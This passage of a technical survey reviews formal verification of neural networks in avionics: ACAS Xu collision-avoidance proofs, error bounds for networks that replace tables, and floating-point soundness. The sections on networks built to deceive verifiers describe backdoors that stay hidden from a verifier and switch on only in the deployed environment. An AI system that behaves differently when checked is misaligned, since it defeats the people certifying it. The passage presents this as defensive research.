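
Fixing the speeds makes verification much easier, but it can also exclude the cases that fail. Bak and Tran ran their backward search on the ACAS Xu prototype networks at the same 200 and 185 feet per second and proved the quantised system safe in about a minute, but they found collisions at other speeds.

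Clavière, Asselin and colleagues analysed five of the prototype networks themselves, those that apply when both aircraft are at the same altitude, in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). The own aircraft flies at 700 feet per second, the intruder flies straight at 600, and the sensors detect it at 8,000 feet. The analysis covers every instant, not just whole seconds, and allows the controller up to a second to compute each advisory. They divided the starting states into 198,764 boxes, each covering 80 feet of the detection circle and 0.01 radians of heading. Whenever a proof failed, they cut the box into eight and tried again, up to twice. To keep the number of branches from growing too large, they merged the closest ones until at most five remained.

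After about 12 days, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The other 9.7% may be safe or unsafe. Most of the difficulty arose when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, where they proved only about 75% of the states safe. They suggest these are the most critical situations for the controller, but the low figure could also reflect looser bounds there, since their method does not search for actual collisions.

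In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (2021), Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used the same five networks with a better shape, the star set, which can have slanted sides and so can rotate without the growth shown in the table above. They chose ten encounters, including a head-on approach and a chase from behind, each with fixed speeds and headings, and proved all ten safe with two tools, NNV and nnenum. With NNV, they let the own aircraft's starting position vary by 100 feet in each direction. With nnenum, they let it vary by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other. In one chase, NNV split its sets so many times that the computer ran out of memory, so they let the position vary in only one direction.

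Their model issues an advisory every two seconds, while ACAS Xu issues one every second. The journal version, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, contrasts the complete proofs for encounters from the side with the 75% that Clavière and colleagues reached. The comparison is uneven because the ten encounters sample small regions, while Clavière and colleagues covered every direction of approach at one pair of speeds. The journal version acknowledges that the ten cases do not cover the whole state space, so all ten proofs can succeed even if the same networks cause collisions elsewhere.

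### Checking only the critical moments

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory avoided long chains of steps. They designed a simple game in which two aircraft fly towards each other at equal horizontal speed and choose a vertical acceleration at each step. The intruder tries to hit the own aircraft, a much harsher assumption than straight flight, but can accelerate only three-quarters as hard. A small network with two hidden layers of 16 nodes controls the own aircraft.

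The team called a state critical if a right action guarantees that the aircraft can still escape at the next step and a wrong action does not. If the network chooses a right action in every critical state, an aircraft that starts in a safe state can always escape. The proof therefore needs only one step, and errors do not build up. The team divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes, of which only about 185,000 were critical.

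The network passed in 21,400 of these, or about 12%. The solver found a counterexample in more than 90% of the rest, so most failures came from the network choosing actions that left it open to a determined intruder, not from over-approximation. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube, which helps explain how a controller with so many faults could look good in simulation.

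### A benchmark for whole encounters

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, defined eight test cases, T1 to T8, for comparing tools. T1 varies only the intruder's starting position, while T8 covers the full operating range of the intruder's position, heading and speed and the own aircraft's speed. Sheikhi and Bak judged T8 to be beyond the tools of the time. No sound tool can prove safety for all of T8 with the original networks, because the four encounters published by Bak and Tran fall within its ranges. Developers can still prove safety for parts of the range, or use T8 to test how quickly a tool finds a collision.

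Sheikhi and Bak also simulated a million encounters for each case. At equal altitude, 0.0008% of the T8 encounters ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight. When it turned steadily, the share rose to 0.04–0.06%, at least 50 times as high. They proposed harder variants with position errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns, delays of up to a quarter of a second, and a detailed model of an F-16 fighter in place of the idealised aircraft.

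Open-loop and closed-loop verification remain largely separate fields. The main track of the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on still uses the open-loop ACAS Xu properties, while *ARCH-COMP*, another annual competition, tests tools on problems in which a network controls a physical system. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools applied to 12 such problems, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) continues the series. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) uses both approaches on one aircraft, with one group of tools for the controller alone and another for the controller combined with the equations of flight.

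## Small networks that replace tables and formulas in avionics

Verification is easier when a network has only a few inputs and replaces a function that engineers already trust, such as a table or a slow calculation. The property to prove is then that, for every input x in the operating range, the network's output f(x) differs from the original value φ(x) by no more than a stated amount. Engineers don't need to invent a list of sensible behaviours like the one Katz and colleagues wrote for ACAS Xu, and the proof needs no equations of motion.

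Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists fuel measurement, flight-level selection and ACAS Xu as avionics functions where small networks replace tables and formulas. Engineers can build these functions in other ways, and use networks mainly to save memory or computing time. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed on the evidence for one such network, a cruising-altitude adviser from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace.

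### A grid and two slopes

Testing a network at every point of a grid proves nothing about the points in between. Zakrzewski's 2002 US patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, extends the test results to those points using limits on how fast each function can change, called Lipschitz constants.

Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, and engineers compare it with the table at points 0.01 apart. The error is at most 0.02 at every grid point. The network's output can change by at most 3 per unit of input, and the table's by at most 4. At worst, one rises while the other falls, so the error can grow by 7 per unit. No input is more than 0.005 from a grid point, which gives

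|f(x) − φ(x)| ≤ 0.02 + (3 + 4) × 0.005 = 0.055

for every x in the range.

The table's slope follows from the differences between neighbouring entries, and the network's slope from its weights. Zakrzewski considered networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose slope never exceeds 1. A hidden node with input weights 3 and 4 and an output weight of 0.2 can therefore change the output by at most √(3² + 4²) × 0.2 = 1 per unit change in input. Adding the limits for all the hidden nodes gives a limit on the whole network's slope. This limit is usually higher than the network's true maximum slope, because it assumes that every node is at its steepest and that all nodes change the output in the same direction. Calculating a separate limit for each small cell of the grid gives tighter limits, since most nodes are nowhere near their steepest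 point in any one cell.

Zakrzewski also described a tighter bound. A network that follows the table closely rises and falls with it, so adding the two slopes is pessimistic. Suppose that the slopes of the two functions differ by at most 0.5 at the grid points, and that this difference changes by at most 20 per unit of input. The error is then at most

0.02 + 0.5 × 0.005 + ½ × 20 × 0.005² = 0.02275,

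on the same grid as before.

The method becomes expensive as the number of inputs grows. A spacing of 0.01 gives 100 cells for one input but 10 billion for five. The bound also gets worse, because the centre of a cell is farther from its corners in higher dimensions. With the numbers from the first example, and slopes measured along a straight line in any direction, the cost grows as follows:

| Inputs | Cells at spacing 0.01 | Error bound | Cells needed to keep the bound at 0.055 |
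|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.055 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.070 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 0.081 | 5.2 million |
| 5 | 10 billion | 0.098 | 560 billion |

Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, proposed replacing the full set of samples with a smaller random one. If about 6,900 random inputs all pass, an engineer can be 99.9% confident that fewer than one input in a thousand fails, however many inputs the network has. This is a statistical guarantee, not a proof, and the failures it allows could all lie in one dangerous part of the input range.

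The 2002 patent was partly a response to neural networks' reputation for unpredictable behaviour. Zakrzewski argued that training can be unpredictable, but a finished network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. By this argument, engineers don't need to examine how the network was trained, and an authority that can certify a table should be able to certify a network that provably matches it. Cofer also suggests that authorities could approve small networks with simple, well-defined inputs, even at DAL A, but he would still require controlled training data and a full learning assurance process alongside the proof.

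### Fuel gauges and the model behind the proof

A network that replaces a table receives the same inputs as the table. A fuel-gauging network may instead have to estimate the fuel mass from several noisy sensors. Zakrzewski handled this case with a simulation of the tank. The state x contains the aircraft's two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the acceleration. From x, the simulation calculates both the true fuel mass φ(x) and the readings ψ(x) that perfect sensors would give, such as pressure, temperature and the travel time of an ultrasonic pulse. The network receives ψ(x) + ζ, where ζ is the sensor noise. Its error has two parts:

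f(ψ(x) + ζ) − φ(x) = [f(ψ(x)) − φ(x)] + [f(ψ(x) + ζ) − f(ψ(x))].

The first part contains no noise, so the grid method can bound it over all tank states. The second part is at most the network's slope limit times the largest possible noise. With a slope limit of 3 and noise of up to 0.01, the second part adds at most 0.03.

These bounds hold only relative to the simulation. If the simulated tank has the wrong shape, a network trained on it will be wrong in the same way, and the proof will not reveal the mistake. Zakrzewski suggested widening the noise limits to cover differences between the simulated and real sensors. He also accepted that an authority might have to certify the simulation and the physical sensors as well as the network.

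*Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) returned to the fuel gauge. An inverse model works backwards from measurements to the state that caused them. The proven limit on the error was much higher than the largest error found by sampling, and the true maximum lies between the two. The limit also varied with the aircraft's roll and pitch. In some regions it was 5–10% at every noise level, which an average over random tests could easily have hidden. These limits suggested that the network needed retraining in those regions.

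It is unclear whether a fuel-gauging network of this kind ever entered service. Zakrzewski's patent, which belonged to Simmonds Precision Products, describes a method for flight software but does not mention an aircraft that used it. Cofer lists fuel measurement as an application but does not say whether any such network is used in flight. A patent is also weak evidence of use, since companies patent many methods they never sell.

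### Keeping the table where the proof fails

Slope limits work poorly when the original function has sudden jumps, and the ACAS Xu table has several. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) describes two. Below 5,000 feet, scores can switch quickly from 0 to 15,000, and the "clear of conflict" score jumps by 4,000 when the previous advisory was a turn. A slope limit steep enough to allow such a jump would make the error bound useless near it.

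Damour and colleagues therefore compared advisories instead of scores and designed a hybrid that keeps part of the table. Before the flight, they divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines. For each box, they list the table's advisories at the corners, then use verifiers to find every advisory the network could give inside the box. The box passes if all the network's advisories are on the table's list. In flight, a checking module determines whether the current state lies in a failed box. If it does, the system uses a stored extract of the table, called the safety net. Otherwise, it runs the network.

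The test covered aircraft at the same altitude, with the own aircraft flying at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. That left three inputs (distance, direction and relative heading) and 304,000 boxes to check. DeepPoly, a fast bound-propagation tool, took about 15 minutes to check the boxes for each set of networks. Two slower tools, Reluplex and Planet, then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly could not settle, mostly where the system orders a turn.

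The hybrid stores the two opposite corners of each failed box, which takes 24 bytes. The number of failed boxes in the table below follows from the memory that Damour and colleagues report:

| Networks | Memory for failed boxes | Failed boxes | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 974 kB | About 41,000 | About 13% |
| Six hidden layers of 50 nodes, retrained | 4.1 kB | About 170 | About 0.06% |
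| Hidden layers shrinking from 128 to 16 nodes | 4.0 kB | About 170 | About 0.06% |

The retrained networks have the same shape as the prototypes, so their size cannot explain the improvement. Damour and colleagues trained on every entry in the table and encouraged overfitting, which is normally a fault but makes sense here because the table contains every answer the network should reproduce. The prototypes may also have been trained on a different version of the table.

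Pagetti (2023) reports that replacing the table with networks cuts memory more than a thousandfold, from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. Damour and colleagues report 150 megabytes for the prototype networks, far more than their parameters need. With either figure, the failed boxes add little memory for this one pair of speeds, although 24 bytes per box leaves no space for the table entries that the safety net must also store.

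Covering all speeds would take much more work, because the table's grid has 121 combinations of the two speeds, or 36.8 million boxes at equal altitude. If the slow tools needed 48 hours for each combination, they would run for about eight months on the same computer. If the same share of boxes failed, the list of failed boxes would take up less than a megabyte for the retrained networks but almost 200 megabytes for the prototypes. Damour and colleagues argue that their chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time, because advisories are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. Their argument is a reason to expect similar results at other speeds, but the proof covers only the speeds they chose.

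The hybrid can also differ from the table. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, and the network must give the same one. In the rest, the table gives different advisories at different corners, and the network may give any of these anywhere in the box, so it can start a turn slightly earlier or later than the table would. The proof does not cover the scores, so the hybrid and the table can differ when the system averages scores over several possible states.

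A perfect copy of the table will repeat any error in it, including one that steers two aircraft into a collision. Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement because authorities had recognised its standardisation. They set out a structured certification argument with 120 elements. They also added simulated encounters because they thought an authority might want more than proof of agreement with the table. They studied the hybrid on a computer and do not report that an authority approved it or that it flew.

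### Refining only where necessary

A uniform grid divides regions where the network is nearly perfect as finely as regions where its errors are large. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a Collins Aerospace method that adapts the grid to the network. The method first divides the input space into regions. For each region, an abstract interpretation tool tries to prove that the network's error stays below a chosen threshold at every point. A region is finished once this proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the method samples or generates new data from the original function, divides the region more finely and tries again.

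Splitting only the regions where the proof fails can considerably reduce the total number of regions. Five inputs with 10 intervals each give 100,000 regions, and halving every interval would produce 3.2 million. If the first proof fails in only 5% of the regions, halving the intervals in those alone leaves 95,000 finished regions and 160,000 new ones, or 255,000 in total. Generating new data can also take a long time when the original function is slow to compute, so Clavière's team uses rules of thumb that keep the amount small.

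Engineers usually use statistics to assess generalisation, a model's ability to perform well on inputs that were not in its training data. An ordinary generalisation bound holds with a certain confidence and usually concerns the average error over inputs drawn at random. Clavière's formal bound holds for every input in a verified region and is not probabilistic.

Finer regions help when a proof fails because the bounds are too loose, but not when the network really exceeds the threshold. The method also needs a small number of inputs with known limits, and a reference function that engineers can evaluate at any point they need. Clavière reports that the method verified the generalisation of a network-based avionics function. The talk's summary does not name the function or give its size or the number of regions, so it is hard to judge how well the method would scale.

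### When there is no original function

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a 2023 collaboration with Collins Aerospace that applied formal methods to a deep neural network for maintenance on the ground. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, which cannot be looked up exactly. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, published versions of the network with test data and properties so that other researchers could try their own tools.

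Without a reference function, the engineers had to describe what a reasonable estimate looks like. They used three kinds of property:

- **Stability.** A small change in the inputs must not change the estimate by more than a set amount. This is local robustness for a number instead of a label.
- **Monotonicity.** When the inputs shift steadily in one direction, the estimate must respond in the expected direction. For example, signs of increasing wear should not lengthen the predicted life.
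- **If-then.** When the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) explain how they made the first two manageable. Global stability concerns every pair of similar inputs, so a verifier would have to reason about two unknown inputs. They fixed one input at a point from the test data, where the network's output is a known number, which reduced the property to a set of linear constraints that existing verifiers accept. They then used abstract interpretation to look for a proof and simulation to look for a counterexample. This settles more cases than abstract interpretation alone, though a case can still end with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

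Fixing one input at a test point also weakens the result, because a proof around each test point does not cover the inputs between those neighbourhoods. Kirov and colleagues left for future work how closely the local properties approximate the global one. A grid cannot fill the gaps as it does for a small table, because even 16 inputs with ten values each give 10^16 combinations.

Researchers use versions of the estimator to compare verifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* included three, all convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across their whole input. The 2024 competition report describes stability problems in which 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, and monotonicity problems with shifts of 5% to 20%. Ladner and colleagues still list the estimator among the benchmarks in 2026.

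A network can be stable and monotonic without being accurate. One that always predicted 1,000 hours would be perfectly stable, and its estimate would never rise as the bearing wore out. The if-then properties could rule out such a network, but only if their expected ranges are correct and narrow enough. Accuracy still has to be measured on real bearings. Monotonicity does have the advantage of being based on physical knowledge of wear rather than a sample of data. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (2024) argues for formal monotonicity analysis in airborne systems more generally.

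EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of its certification objectives. It also found that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models with many inputs. The project was a demonstration and did not recommend particular methods or tools. EASA does not say whether any airline relies on the estimator, so the proofs count as study results rather than evidence accepted by an authority for a system in service.

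### Inputs that cannot occur

The choice of input set can also produce misleading failures. Engineers often take the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and verify the network on every combination within those ranges. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Cong Liu of Collins Aerospace (not the Liu whose survey of verification algorithms appears earlier) objects that this treats the inputs as independent, when physical measurements are often strongly correlated. An aircraft's altitude might range from 0 to 40,000 feet and the outside air pressure from 188 to 1,013 hectopascals, but sea-level pressure does not occur at 40,000 feet, so a counterexample there is not evidence about how the network behaves in its ODD.

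Most of a box can consist of input combinations that cannot occur. If two inputs each run from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, the possible pairs fill only 19% of the square. With five such inputs that all stay within 0.1 of one another, the possible combinations fill less than 0.05% of the box. A proof for the whole box is still valid because it covers the possible inputs too, but it may fail, or take far longer, because of inputs that the network will never receive.

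Liu's remedy is to verify the network on the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every data point. For points x₁ to xₙ, it consists of all weighted averages

λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, where every λ is at least 0 and they add up to 1.

The hull has flat sides, so linear constraints describe it exactly, and leading verifiers can use it without modification. In the example with two inputs, the constraints x − y ≤ 0.1 and y − x ≤ 0.1 remove the impossible corners. Liu reports that the approach worked in case studies of industrial-scale aerospace networks.

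A hull can still be too large when the inputs follow a curve. A hull that includes the standard pressures at sea level and 40,000 feet also includes the point halfway between them, which is about 600 hectopascals at 20,000 feet. The standard pressure at that altitude is about 466 hectopascals, and ordinary weather would never raise it to 600. The hull can also be too small if, for example, the training flights never included an unusually cold day. It may then exclude conditions that a real aircraft will meet, and the proof will not cover them. A box drawn around the same data has this weakness too, but it usually leaves more room for error.

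Zakrzewski's proof for the fuel gauge avoids much of this problem because it divides up the possible states of the tank and calculates the readings from them. The proof therefore excludes readings that contradict each other by more than the allowed noise. Unlike a hull, which requires only data, this method requires a trustworthy model of the sensors.

Neither approach covers faulty sensors. A blocked pressure tube can produce a combination of altitude and pressure that lies outside the hull, and the network will still return an answer. A system that relies on a proof over the hull would therefore need to check in flight that its inputs lie inside the hull, and switch to a backup when they don't.

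## When the deployed arithmetic differs from the proof

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a formula over the real numbers. The computer that runs the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of almost every operation. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 significant binary digits, so it can store every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) but not 2⁵³ + 1. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ therefore gives 2⁵³ again, and so does adding a second 1. If the program adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and the format can store 2⁵³ + 2:

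(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) = 2⁵³ + 2.

A node in a network may add thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the processor and the software library. Some libraries also use shortcuts, such as Winograd's algorithm for convolutions, which run faster but introduce larger rounding errors. The same trained network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, and both may differ from the exact result of the formula. This is one reason EASA asks developers to show that conversion to the target hardware preserves a model's behaviour.

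Rounding can break a property in the running program even when that property has been proved for the exact formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function defined as x / (1 + |x|). Its exact value always rises with x. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, it is 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. Adding 1 takes the denominator past 16, where the numbers that the format can store are twice as far apart, and the computer rounds the denominator up enough to lower the result.

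### Inputs that break a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for failures in networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained two small image classifiers to resist small changes, one on the MNIST set of handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10. They checked both with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and then searched for a counterexample in three steps:

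1. Take a test image that MIPVerify proves robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds. Changing the brightness by another ten-millionth would make it fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted variation of this image in which the correct label has the smallest lead.
3. Make tiny random changes to that variation, without leaving the permitted range, until the program that runs the network gives the wrong label.

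They tried 32 images from each data set on five implementations of the same networks, all available in the PyTorch software library:

| Implementation | MNIST failures (of 32) | CIFAR-10 failures (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
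| Graphics processor, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. In 18 of them, the program already mislabelled the image from the second step, so the third was unnecessary. The researchers had moved the images to the edge of a proof, so these rates do not estimate how often a proof fails for an ordinary photograph.

Loose bounds give some protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard still fooled CROWN on all five implementations when they could choose the network's weights as well as its input. They also warn against proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and then claiming it only for 0.09999, because the numerical error could exceed that margin.

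### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Someone who submits a network for approval may have designed it to fool the verifier. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network around a node that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is larger than 2⁵³. The deployed program adds the 1 last and gets 1. The optimisation software inside the verifier, MIPVerify, rearranges the sum, in effect computes ω + 1 − ω, and gets 0. The node acts as a switch, and because of the 0, MIPVerify treats it as always off. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 8,500 combinations of settings the researchers tried, with each of three optimisers.

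A weight of ω = 2⁵⁴ would make an inspector suspicious, so the disguised network spreads it over 20 or 50 extra layers. With 20 layers, the typical weight is about 6.5. The disguised network fooled MIPVerify in the vast majority of cases at this value of ω and in all cases with a larger ω.

They then used the switch to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input, to an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests never trigger the backdoor. A robustness check with a radius of 0.1 should find a counterexample for every image. MIPVerify reported one for only 4.38% of test images, the same percentage as for the clean network.

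Zombori and colleagues also found that they could defend against the attack by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion, so that the two huge weights no longer cancel. This permanently disables the backdoor in about half of cases. In the other half, the backdoor still works, but MIPVerify found a counterexample for 98.3% of the test images. Either outcome would be acceptable if an authority approved the altered network instead of the original. The defence is specific to this attack, and the researchers expect that other attacks exist.

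### Theoretical and practical soundness

MIPVerify failed here because of rounding inside the verifier. Careful developers can prevent that by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues showed in their 2025 paper that this is not enough, and they distinguish two kinds of soundness:

- **Theoretical soundness** means that the verifier's bounds contain the output of the exact formula, even though the verifier itself computes with rounded numbers.
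- **Practical soundness** means that the bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce in the environment where it runs, including environments where the order of operations varies from run to run.

Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, illustrates the difference with the sum from the start of this section:

| Order of addition | 64-bit result | Exact value | Interval bounds |
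|---|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 only |

Every interval contains the exact value, so a verifier that uses any of these orders is theoretically sound. But if the verifier adds 1 + 1 first and the deployed program starts with 2⁵³, the program outputs 2⁵³, which lies outside the verifier's bounds. The proof is then wrong for the program, even though it is correct for the formula.

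An attacker can exploit this with a group of nodes that detects its environment. The expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, so its value shows which precision is in use. Sums like those in the table show the order of addition, which can differ between ordinary and graphics processors. Szász and colleagues connected such detectors to backdoors that stay off in the verifier's environment and turn on in another. They tested several well-known verifiers and found all vulnerable. They conclude that no verifier they know of is practically sound, and argue that practical soundness is also much harder to compute.

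Sources disagree about whether verification tools are sound under floating-point arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists a few that their developers designed to be sound for rounded execution, including DeepPoly, which Damour and colleagues used for the first pass of their ACAS Xu hybrid. The disagreement is largely about which execution environments a tool must cover to be called sound. Jia and Rinard explain that such tools allow for rounding when a program adds up products directly, but that a Winograd convolution or a lower-precision chip would invalidate the result. They want developers to state which implementations their proofs cover.

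Murray also notes that almost none of the tools in the annual verification competition account for rounding in the network itself. PyRAT, which quickly proved ACAS Xu property 1, guards against rounding errors in its own calculations, but its guarantee still applies to the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Most of the competition's ACAS Xu proofs therefore have the same limitation.

### How often ordinary networks are affected

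All the successful attacks by Zombori and Szász used networks built for the purpose. Evidence from ordinary trained networks suggests that accidental failures are rare in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, but none of these studies measured how often such failures occur on the inputs networks receive in use.

Reassuringly, when Zombori and colleagues changed every weight in the clean MNIST classifier by up to one part in a million, MIPVerify's verdict stayed the same for every test image. Murray searched for false certificates on three trained classifiers and found them on all three. In 32-bit arithmetic, the failures involved changes far too small to matter for the task. In 16-bit formats, which round much more coarsely, failures with meaningfully large changes were easier to find.

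Rounding can also remove a violation. Manino and colleagues translated competition problems for six small control and prediction networks into C code and re-ran the known counterexamples for 208 of them. For two problems, none of the counterexamples violated the property in the C code. They had no comparable way to re-check the problems that competition tools had reported as proved.

None of these studies involved a network in service. An engineer with an honestly trained network faces practical risk mainly from inputs where the top two outputs almost tie, and that risk grows as the precision falls. An authority that receives a network from someone else can take little reassurance from the average case, because the supplier chooses the weights.

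### Adding the rounding error to the proof

Murray's remedy starts from a slope limit, the same idea that Zakrzewski used for tables. Suppose the correct label leads another label by a margin m, and the slope limit L bounds how fast this margin can change. The label is then safe within a radius ε if m is greater than L × ε. Murray adds two error terms:

m − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at any permitted variation. With a margin of 1.0, a slope limit of 3 and a radius of 0.3, the exact check passes because 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is less than 1.0. If rounding could change the margin by another 0.15, the total is 1.05 and the new check fails, so no certificate is issued.

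The method calculates the error bound layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the previous bound by the most that layer can amplify a change in its input, then adds the layer's own rounding error. If every layer could double an error and added 0.001, the bound would be 0.001 after one layer, 0.003 after two and 0.007 after three. The method also checks that no number in the calculation can grow too large for the number format.

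It rejected every one of at least 30 false certificates for each of eight combinations of network and number format. On the ordinary test images, in 32-bit arithmetic, the cost varied widely:

| Data set | Radius (straight-line distance over all pixels) | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% |
| Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% |
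| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% |

The loss is largest for CIFAR-10 because each image contains 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 for the other two datasets, so more rounding errors accumulate. Before deployment, engineers can recover part of the loss by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how much the 32-bit output differs on each test image. With this refinement, 25.57% of CIFAR-10 images were both correctly labelled and certified, compared with 35.95% in exact arithmetic.

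The bounds are useful only if the number of inputs to a node, multiplied by the relative error of one operation, is far below 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, this product is about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic. In the standard 16-bit format, where one operation can have a relative error of up to one part in 2,048, it is 1.5. The method certified none of the standard test images in 16-bit arithmetic, so it does not help where rounding is most dangerous. It also covers only fully connected ReLU networks and does not explicitly handle mixed precision or other departures from standard arithmetic.

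### Integers instead of rounded fractions

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem. A 64-bit integer can store 2⁵³ + 1, and adding integers gives the same answer in any order as long as the total fits the format. Developers already quantise many networks, converting them to small integers to save memory and energy.

Jia and Rinard describe a related technique for hardware that still uses fractions. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, then every exact product or sum of products is a multiple of s₀ × s₁. If s₀ and s₁ are both 1/16, the possible answers are 1/256 apart. A program whose error is less than half that gap can recover the exact answer by rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256.

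If the deployed network is quantised, the proof must concern the quantised version. Quantisation changes the weights, so a property proved of the original network may not hold for the quantised one. Szász also notes that quantised models often lose considerable accuracy. When Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had studied how to train and verify quantised networks much less than real-valued ones.

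### Verifying the code that runs

Engineers can also verify the program instead of the formula. General software verifiers read source code and reason about the exact bits it produces, so their proofs can include rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers in advance for most problems by design or exhaustive testing, and from competition results for the rest. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program:

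| Tool | Correct | False alarm | False proof | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools were right on 11% of the programs and wrong on 3%. Many false alarms came from mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose code was not available to the tools. Supplying that code almost eliminated the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected programs. PeSCo made fewer errors, but all ten were false proofs, which are more dangerous than false alarms.

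Size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about single layers but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 control problems taken from the neural network competition, and no other tool solved any. ESBMC had the best record of the tools that made no errors, though all the researchers help develop it. They used the 2024 version; the 2026 version solved 114 problems, again without errors.

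For a function with a single 32-bit input, a computer can run the program on all 4.3 billion possible values, as Manino and colleagues did to establish many of their correct answers. Two such inputs give about 18 billion billion combinations, too many to run in practice. Bak and Tran's controller uses rounded inputs, so engineers could check every possible input on the target computer, with its own arithmetic.

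### Bugs in the verifiers

Verification tools also make basic errors. Most tools in the 2026 neural network competition made at least one error, as described earlier. Jia and Rinard cite reports that both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave incorrect results on large problems. Manino and colleagues traced a surge of wrong verdicts from the 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC to a faulty algorithm, which went unnoticed until they released their first set of problems with known answers. The number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero, but rose to ten in 2025.

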